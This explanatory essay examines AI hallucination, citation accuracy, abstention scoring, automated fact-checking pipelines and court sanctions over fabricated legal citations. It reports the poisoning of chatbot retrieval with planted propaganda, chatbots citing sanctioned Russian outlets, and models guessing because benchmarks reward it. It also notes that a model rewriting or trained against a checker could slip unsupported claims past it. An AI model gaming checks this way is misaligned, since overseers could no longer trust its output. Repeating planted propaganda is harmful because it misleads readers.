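The 57% is how often the model cited a decoy passage under the conditions most likely to produce such citations. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The decoy passages were already on the right subject, and some may have supported the answer. Command R+ also writes an answer without citations before it writes the cited version, which makes it easy to attach citations afterwards. The experiment tested only a compressed copy of one model, which is now old. The result also doesn't prove that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken an answer from the original passage and then picked the wrong citation label.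 Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary and think that confirming its assumptions would require looking at the model's internal states.

The result is still worrying for fields where the sources are hard to read. A lawyer may need an hour to decide whether an appellate opinion supports a proposition, and may be tempted to assume that the system reached its answer by reading the case. If the system answered from its training data and then searched for support, the citation shows only that one favorable case exists, and the same search may have returned unfavorable ones.

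The best reply is that a false claim is easier to catch with a bad citation than with none, because the citation leaves a mismatch that a reader, an opponent or a separate program can find. The check has to be independent of the model, but the citation can come from the model itself. "May never" also looks too strong, because software can force quotes to match a document, and Rao and colleagues found that a tool for testing links nearly eliminates dead ones. Even an unfaithful citation can serve a reader who only wants to check the claim, much as reviewers judge a scientist's reference by what it contains, regardless of when the scientist found it.

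Checking citations is less effective when a model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees with its answer. The page and the answer match, so someone has to search for evidence against the answer.

### Planted sources

Even when the model used the cited page and reported it accurately, the page may be false. Some people publish material to get AI systems to retrieve and cite it, a business called generative engine optimization, which is the AI counterpart of search engine optimization. carlmiller.co's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 companies in the trade. It describes the hostile version as poisoning retrieval, in which an attacker plants material on the live web and doesn't need to tamper with the model.

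In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, in which Miller, Perry and Devine tested what happens when such material comes from a propaganda outlet. They chose the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models questions based on them in English, French and German.

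According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, a report for Euronews, 16.6% of 3,000 chatbot responses treated material from an EU-sanctioned foundation as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the foundation, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited an article by the foundation as evidence for the claim that processed human flesh was reaching Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. A test of citation precision could have counted that citation as a success, because the foundation had published the claim.

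OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model, which only developers could use. Mistral said the raw model in the test was different from its finished product. The rates might be lower in the chatbots most people use.

Readers can't always identify a planted source from its web address. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes an article from the Russian state outlet RT that reached ChatGPT's answers through an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it. ChatGPT listed it beside verified sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes, which made it look authoritative. Across four chatbots, 18% of 300 answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view.

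Users sometimes ask for propaganda outlets by name. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied links and excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions, while Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much of a threat this is. The most reassuring evidence comes from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025). In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and only four of those used the links to back disinformation. But of the other 30,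 just one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports."

The Pravda links appeared almost entirely in answers to very narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. In their view, disinformation gets through only when a user asks a highly specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

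GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested those conditions. Every question concerned something that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning, so the figures aren't comparable with the 5%. Going by GDI's percentages, about a fifth of all 128 Claude answers and a third of Mistral's presented the claim as true, which is a closer comparison.

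Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Someone who asks about a major event will usually get an answer based on decent reporting, but someone who asks about a single village may not, and is also less likely to recognize a false answer. The hoax about bixonimania, a made-up eye disease, worked in the same way because only the hoaxers had written about the disease.

Blocking known propaganda sites may improve the links more than the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the change and for only one afterwards. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, though the test was too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds, readers could see more respectable sources beside the same false claims.

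### Old sources, missing context and unsupported conclusions

A genuine source can be out of date. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin to many people in their fifties at raised risk of a first heart attack or stroke. In 2022 it replaced this with a case-by-case decision for people aged 40 to 59, and advised those aged 60 or over not to start. An answer that cites the 2016 document can report it accurately and still give advice the task force has dropped.

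A citation to a retracted paper can give false assurance because copies on other websites may carry no retraction notice. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and an AI answer that repeats the paper's claim would still match the text of an old copy. Citing a case that a later court has overruled creates the same problem in law.

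Selective quotation misleads by leaving out the part that matters, even when the source is current and reliable. A trial report might state that a drug shrank tumors and, two paragraphs later, that the patients who took it did not live longer. Software that forces quotes to match the document can't stop a system from quoting only the first finding, because that quote is accurate.

An omitted caveat can have the same effect without any quotation. GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian defense ministry as its source. Claude also named the ministry, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Both identified the claim's source correctly, but only Claude gave the reader a reason to doubt it. Whether a caveat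 appears can also depend on chance. Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

A chatbot can also combine accurate sources into a conclusion that none of them states. In the 1980s, doctors knew that certain extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and that certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats. Many inferred that the drugs would save lives. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Before the trial, a chatbot could have cited accurate sources for both premises and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

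These faults can occur together in a short answer. Suppose a woman with advanced kidney disease takes spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium. She tells a chatbot this and asks how to lower her blood pressure without another pill. The chatbot replies that salt substitutes containing potassium lower blood pressure, and cites a review of trials. It also says that one such substitute cut strokes by 14% in a trial of about 21,000 people in rural China, and cites the trial report. It then suggests that she switch from regular salt to a potassium substitute.

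Both factual statements are true and their citations support them, so citation recall and precision for those statements are 100%. But the trial excluded people with serious kidney disease and people taking drugs like hers. Her kidneys can't clear the extra potassium, and a high enough level can stop her heart.

Defenders of verifiable answers can accept all these examples, because they claim only that a citation gives people something to examine. GDI similarly holds that an answer may cite even hostile state media if it names the site clearly and puts the site's claims in context, since the reader can then investigate.

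How well checking citations works depends on where the problem is. Reading the rest of the cited page would expose a selective quotation or a missing caveat. Searching for the publisher's name would expose an unreliable publisher such as the Foundation to Battle Injustice. A retraction may not appear on the copy that the reader opens, although software can compare citations with a list of retracted papers. If the answer draws a bad inference from good sources, the error isn't on any of the cited pages, and spotting it takes someone who knows the subject.

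The woman with kidney disease could open the trial report, but she might not know to check which patients the trial excluded, as her pharmacist would. Without citations, the same advice would have been just as dangerous and the pharmacist would have had nothing to look up, but the woman might have been less inclined to follow it.

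## The case for removing errors before anyone reads them

A pharmacist might have caught the error in the advice about potassium salt, but the woman with kidney disease had no pharmacist with her when she read it. A third group concludes that her safety shouldn't have depended on how well anyone read the answer. Factories test pills for contamination before shipping them, so patients don't have to. Similarly, the group wants AI companies to make models more accurate, get them to decline questions they can't answer, and have software check each answer before it appears.

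Citations are still useful on this view, even if people never open the links, because software can check a claim much more easily when it comes with a named passage. A program would check each citation before any person read it.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that hallucination has two main causes. Learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

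Pretraining, the first stage, fits a model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, on a test that contains equal numbers of each. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set cutoff. They then prove that

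error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − two corrections

The first correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The second measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining pushes it toward zero. A model that has never seen someone's birthday tells the right date from wrong ones no better than chance, so its error rate at sorting them is about 50%. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% when the model writes the date, about the same as guessing among 365 days.

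Similar reasoning gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

References don't fit this rule well. Most papers turn up in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so the rule predicts few errors, yet models often invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai and colleagues' paper that *Nature* published in 2026, suggests that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. If so, it makes more sense to look references up than to wait for models to recall them better.

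Later training could remove many of these errors, because a model can learn to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than a blank. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing false statements. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so a version that guesses when unsure tends to beat an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know."

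Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing than by abstaining when a search finds nothing useful. But OpenAI concludes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its blog post about the paper, that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes and stating the charge in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

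*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. Most tests now have no penalty, which corresponds to *t* = 0.

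Some exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers. The newer idea is to tell the model how large the penalty is. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong capacity limit for an elevator is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A model that adjusted to the stated penalty could be cautious about drug doses and answer trivia more freely.

The ranking of two small OpenAI models depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, but a penalty of even a tenth of a point per mistake would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy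 rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they disagree. These are the results when the questions didn't mention scoring, with the error rates worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
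|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the questions included the scoring rules, a version of the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

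Stating the penalty didn't make the models good at predicting whether their answers were correct. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The experiment shows that the new scoring would favor a safeguard that already exists, but it is far from showing that the scoring would reduce hallucination in products, because the researchers didn't train a model under the new rule. They also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be.

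### Hallucination and abstention in current models

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one that asks hard factual questions in fields including health and law. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

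Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. It declines the remaining 9% or answers them only partly. When it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and the lowest on the current board is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 if each mistake lost 3 points and −29 if each lost 9. For someone who wants answers only at 90% confidence, using the top model on this test would be worse than having no answers at all, unless it declined more often when told the threshold.

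A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly all of them. On an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate therefore needs to appear next to accuracy, or the penalty needs to combine the two.

These are hard questions that test recall, so the figures aren't estimates of how often a chatbot with web search is wrong about ordinary matters. But models aren't fully dependable on easy questions either. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best result is 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

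Artificial Analysis applies a much harsher rule to legal work. Its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### A checking pipeline

Abstention helps only when a model has some sign that it might be wrong. A separate program can look for the other errors. It splits the draft into single claims and checks each one in roughly this order, with the cheap tests first:

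1. **Does the source exist?** The program looks up the reference in a catalog, such as PubMed for medicine or a database of court decisions. It has to compare every field, because an invented reference may combine a real title with another paper's identifier.
2. **Does the quotation match word for word?** The program searches the source for the exact string, ignoring differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks. This confirms that the words are there, but not who said them. An article that quotes a minister and her critic would pass even if the answer swapped their names.
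3. **Does the passage entail the claim?** This takes judgment, so the program usually hands the claim and the passage to a language model and asks for a verdict.
4. **Is the source still current?** The program compares a paper with lists of retractions, a guideline with its latest version, and a court decision with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. Someone, or another model, then has to decide whether a newer version changes the claim.
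5. **What happens on failure?** The program can search for a better source, have the model rewrite the claim, delete it, send it to a person or decline the whole question.

Asking the model whether something exists is a weaker test than checking a catalog, but it helps. *PhantomBench* (2026) gave six small open models made-up concepts. The models accepted a concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it existed. A second question could have caught some of the errors in their explanations.

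How a system handles a claim that fails the tests matters as much as the tests themselves. Searching again can save a good claim that has a poor citation. Zhang and colleagues found much better quotes for Claude Opus 5's clinical claims in passages that the model already had. Rewriting is riskier, because the model may keep rewording an unsupported claim until the checker misses it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will. Training a model to pass the checker would make this worse, because wording that gets past the checker would earn the same reward as a real correction.

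The pipeline checks whether sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true, so an answer that quoted the bixonimania preprints accurately would pass the first three checks. In the advice to the woman with kidney disease, both factual statements would pass, but a checker given her question as well as the answer could flag the suggestion that she switch salts, because neither source supports it for someone with her condition.

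### How well models judge support

Deciding whether a passage entails a claim is the least certain of these checks. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) applied it to 97 randomized trials from a 2023 Cochrane review of programs to prevent mental disorders, in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. They asked three OpenAI models to judge each trial's risk of bias (flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result). The models answered a standard set of questions and explained each answer. Human reviewers had already judged the same trials.

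To check an answer, software cut the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters. It searched them using the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and retrieved the five passages whose words matched best. GPT-5 then read those passages and returned one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. It also had to quote the text behind each verdict.

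The judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the claims, depending on the model that wrote them. GPT-5 did best, at 64.3%. Yet its overall conclusions about risk of bias matched the human reviewers' every time on a simplified two-way scale and 91% of the time on the full scale. On the five kinds of bias, the three models' two-way accuracy ranged from 78% to 98%. (The range in the abstract, 90% to 98%, omits the weaker results for missing data and for how trials measured outcomes.) A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have missed the unsupported claims.

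Liang and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the judge didn't find support for it in the retrieved passages, so their results don't show that the models made up a third of what they wrote. Support rose steadily as they increased the number of passages from one to three to five, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. The search matched words, so it could also miss a paraphrase. Some answers concern what a report leaves out, such as "no information" on a question, which no passage is likely to state.

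The verdicts also depended on which model was the judge. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-5, it marked many more claims as out of scope instead of deciding whether the text supported them. GPT-5 also judged its own output as well as that of the other two models, and Liang and colleagues warn that a single judge may be systematically biased. The process took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial, which is slow for a chatbot but very fast for a systematic review. Liang and colleagues suggest sending unsupported and contradicted claims to an expert, and they advise against running the system without one for now.

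Several AI judges may do better than one. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had five models from different developers vote on whether claims in summaries of cancer research matched the original title and abstract. Human experts reviewed a sample of 631 claims. The panel agreed most with the experts when a claim needed four of the five votes to pass. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was then 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

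The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.43, and the models' was 0.40. Whether a passage supports a claim is often debatable, so no checker can agree with everyone. Stenzl and colleagues also had GPT-4o alter true claims, some slightly, some moderately and some until they contradicted the text. The models rejected most of the contradictions but had more trouble catching slight changes. A slight change, such as turning "may reduce deaths" into "reduces deaths," can be serious in medicine. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

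A checker that correctly identifies unsupported claims can still do damage if those claims are then deleted. The panel classed 40.6% of the claims in lay summaries written by people as unsupported, compared with 9.6% in the AI-written scientific summaries. The two sets covered different papers, but Stenzl and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that people add background to help ordinary readers. Deleting every unsupported claim would also remove much of that background.

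### What a good checker leaves behind

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, so it flags 135 claims, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. Of the 865 claims that pass, 10 are unsupported, which reduces the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 1.2%. If errors are scattered at random, the chance that a ten-claim answer contains at least one unsupported claim falls from 65% to 11%.

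The same arithmetic with other invented figures shows what the result depends on.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Share caught | Flags | Flags that are right | Claims that pass | Unsupported claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 135 | 90 (67%) | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 100 | 60% | 105 | 60 (57%) | 895 | 40 (4.5%) |
| 20 | 90% | 67 | 18 (27%) | 933 | 2 (0.2%) |

The last row describes a more accurate model with the same checker. Readers see fewer errors, but nearly three-quarters of the flags are now false alarms. An expert who reviews the flags may start dismissing them without checking, so checkers have to produce fewer false alarms as models improve.

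### Lost coverage

A system that removes errors will also remove some good answers. In the first example, deleting every flagged claim would lose 45 sound ones, or 5% of the total. Declining to answer can lose far more. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* reports that models which often declined to explain made-up concepts also tended to decline to explain real ones. The losses are probably greatest for rare diseases and obscure points of law, where models are least reliable and a doctor or lawyer may most want help.

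Abstaining does not always lose good answers, though. On one *KGHaluBench* measure, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered correctly 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Llama's extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. A wrong dose can also kill a patient, while a refusal leaves the doctor no worse informed than before she asked.

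*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention," in which the model declines to answer but explains where to find reliable information. A lawyer could get the supported part of an answer and a note that the search found no court decision on the remaining point. But a system that declines too often may lead people to use one with weaker checks.

### Shared blind spots

A checker built from a language model may have learned the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the experiment with repeated answers, each model compared its two answers and declined when they disagreed, but between 9% and 20% of its responses were still wrong. In many of these cases, the model must have made the same mistake twice or failed to notice that its answers differed.

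A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of 100 unsupported claims independently, one claim gets past both. If they miss the same claims, all 10 do. Either way, the second checker can add false alarms. If those are also independent, the two together would flag about 88 of the 900 sound claims, while one checker alone would flag 45.

Supporters can reduce the overlap by using catalogs and exact text matching wherever possible, because these don't share a language model's errors. They can also use judges from different developers. The modest agreement among the models in the cancer study suggests that they didn't all make the same errors, which makes a vote useful. None of this helps when the source itself is false, because every judge reads the same page.

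### Readers who relax

People who know that software has checked an answer may stop checking it themselves. This is less of a worry than it was with citations, because a good checker removes so many errors. In the earlier example of harm, 6% of answers without citations were both wrong and accepted. If a checker cut the error rate to 1.2% of claims, no more than that share would be both wrong and accepted, even if readers believed everything.

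A poor checker can still leave people worse off. If the false alarm rate is the same 5%, and readers go from accepting 60% of unsupported claims to accepting all the ones they see, the checker has to catch at least 46% of unsupported claims before it does any good. The claims it misses may also be the ones people would find hardest to spot.

A hospital or law firm therefore needs to know what share of errors the checker catches before it lets its staff review answers less carefully. It can't work this out from the finished answers, because the errors left in them are the ones the checker missed. It has to plant known errors, including subtle ones from its own field, and count how many the checker finds.

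## The case for holding the professional responsible

Even a hospital that has tested its checker will miss some errors, and a doctor will eventually sign a note that contains one. A fourth group thinks that whoever signs a medical note, a brief or a news story must verify it, whether the draft came from a chatbot, a search engine or an intern. A contributor to Above the Law, a legal news site, concedes that AI tools produce errors but argues that when fake cases end up in court filings, "the fault lies with legal practitioners."

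Supporters argue that professionals are trained to check sources. A lawyer, for example, knows how to find a decision and tell whether it is still good law. Professionals also owe a duty to clients, patients or the public, who mostly can't check sources themselves. Those who neglect that duty can lose money or a license. The rule is also easy to apply, because a judge who finds an invented case in a filing knows the lawyer never read it, whatever caused the chatbot to invent it.

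### The duty to check

Courts are the best place to test this view, because judges often publish their reasons when a lawyer fails to check. In US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Judges can sanction a signer who breaks this rule even in good faith. They can also punish abuse of the court under their inherent powers, but ordinarily only if they find bad faith.

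In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case about precedents invented by ChatGPT, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers who cited them had acted in bad faith. After the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin, Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for continuing to defend the cases, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

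England's leading case, Ayinde v Haringey, followed in June 2025. A barrister for a man seeking housing from his local council had cited five cases that didn't exist. The High Court decided the case together with a bank dispute in which 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist. In that dispute, the client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges compared the duty to check AI research to a lawyer's duty to check a trainee's work. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. They also thought guidance alone wasn't working, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

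The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible because it ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's contract summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate may not need to check all the rest. But a lawyer must review everything that goes to a court, including every citation. The opinion is only advice, since the states make the binding rules.

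### Rulings from 2026

Opposing lawyers are supposed to catch false citations, as they did in Mata. But in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited cases that don't exist, four in the city's filings and two in the lawyer's. The judge, Sharion Aycock, raised the problem after the court couldn't find the cases.

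Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who prepared the filings with AI and a local lawyer who signed them without reading them. Aycock ruled that all four had broken Rule 11, because lawyers can't pass their duty under the rule to software or a colleague. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 she removed all four from the case and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years.

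A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had violated professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The local lawyer had still taken responsibility for the errors. Both judges held the local lawyers to the duty but differed over how severely to punish a lawyer for failing it when someone else wrote the brief.

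In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, a Florida appeal, Rothstein-Youakim (2026), writing for the court, describes 46 hallucinations in two briefs by the same lawyer. The first brief contained 31 citations or quotations that misrepresented real cases. For example, the lawyer cited a decision about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on buyers who acquire property in good faith. After the bank's lawyers pointed out some of the errors, the reply brief added 15 more, including a made-up case. Software that only checked whether each case existed would have missed nearly all of these errors.

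The court ordered the lawyer to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the supporting passages highlighted. He ignored the order for more than a month, and later said he hadn't fully appreciated that AI could invent citations. The court fined him $1,500, made him pay the bank's legal fees for answering the first brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar. The fine was small by recent standards, since another appeals court had imposed $15,000.

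A New Mexico lawyer's brief appealing a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Public radio station KANW (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt over fabricated witnesses and testimony. A database of court decisions would not reveal this kind of error. Someone has to read the trial record, which the lawyer on an appeal should have done anyway.

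### Counting the cases

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, though in some of the cases nobody confirmed the use of AI.

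Charlotin's running total can only rise as he adds cases, but the number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, the decline is better evidence for improving the models than for punishing lawyers.

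None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose that number grows from 10,000 to 40,000 a year while the share with a false citation that a court notices falls from 2% to 1%. The number of cases would double, from 200 to 400, even though the rate had halved. AI use does seem to be growing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

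The count also depends on which cases can be found. Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States, where court documents are easier to get, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a case is visible only if someone got caught and the court reported it. A falling count could therefore mean that errors are getting harder to notice. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

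### Rules that make checking easier

In one response, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) changed its filing rules, effective June 15, so that a signature also certifies that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. The court did not ask for public comment first. The change removes an excuse, but a lawyer who signs briefs without reading them can still sign without checking the citations.

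The Florida appeals court's demand for highlighted copies would be more effective if it applied to every brief from the start. A lawyer can't mark the supporting passage without opening the case, and the judge and the other side could then check the passage in seconds. Parties to appeals in England already do something similar when they file copies of their main authorities with the relevant passages marked. Asking for copies after a brief is filed can also expose invented cases. Ropes & Gray's *New Mexico* describes a self-represented plaintiff who cited nonexistent cases in 2025 and failed to supply copies when the court asked for them.

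Links to a public database may be even better than copies of cases, because a chatbot can fake a copy, as ChatGPT did in Mata. In Ontario, lawyers must certify that the authorities in their written arguments are authentic, and they often link those authorities to a free database. In Ko v. Li (2025), one link led to an unrelated case and another to an error page.

### Doctors and editors

Doctors have a similar duty but face fewer checks. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing authorities, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI. But nobody has the same motive to check a medical note that an opposing lawyer has to check a brief. To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused an injury. A made-up reference in a medical note may therefore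 have no consequences unless a patient comes to harm, whereas a lawyer can be penalized for citing a fake case even if the legal point is correct.

Malpractice law can also discourage doctors from following useful AI advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that doctors face the least legal risk when they follow standard care, so the law encourages them to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done without it. The FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can review also leaves the final check to the doctor.

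Publishers are generally liable for a defamatory statement they repeat, even if someone else made it up. But in the United States, public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and careless checking usually isn't enough. A politician misquoted by an AI tool will more often get a correction than damages. The main pressure on editors comes from readers and the person quoted, so a false statement about someone who never sees the story may go uncorrected.

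### Where the duty falls short

Sanctions haven't stopped the filings. One of the drafters in the Mississippi case cited more nonexistent authorities in a bankruptcy court filing in March 2026, two months after apologizing to Aycock at a hearing. Aycock hadn't yet sanctioned her, but the drafter already knew about the problem.

Training doesn't guarantee checking either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents told him that his brief contained fabricated quotations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

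Small fines give lawyers little financial incentive to check citations. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and reading the relevant part of each takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take five hours, or $1,000 of the lawyer's time at $200 an hour. If a lawyer who skips the check has a 2% chance of being fined $1,500, the average cost of skipping it is only $30. The fine would have to reach $50,000 to make checking worthwhile on financial grounds alone.

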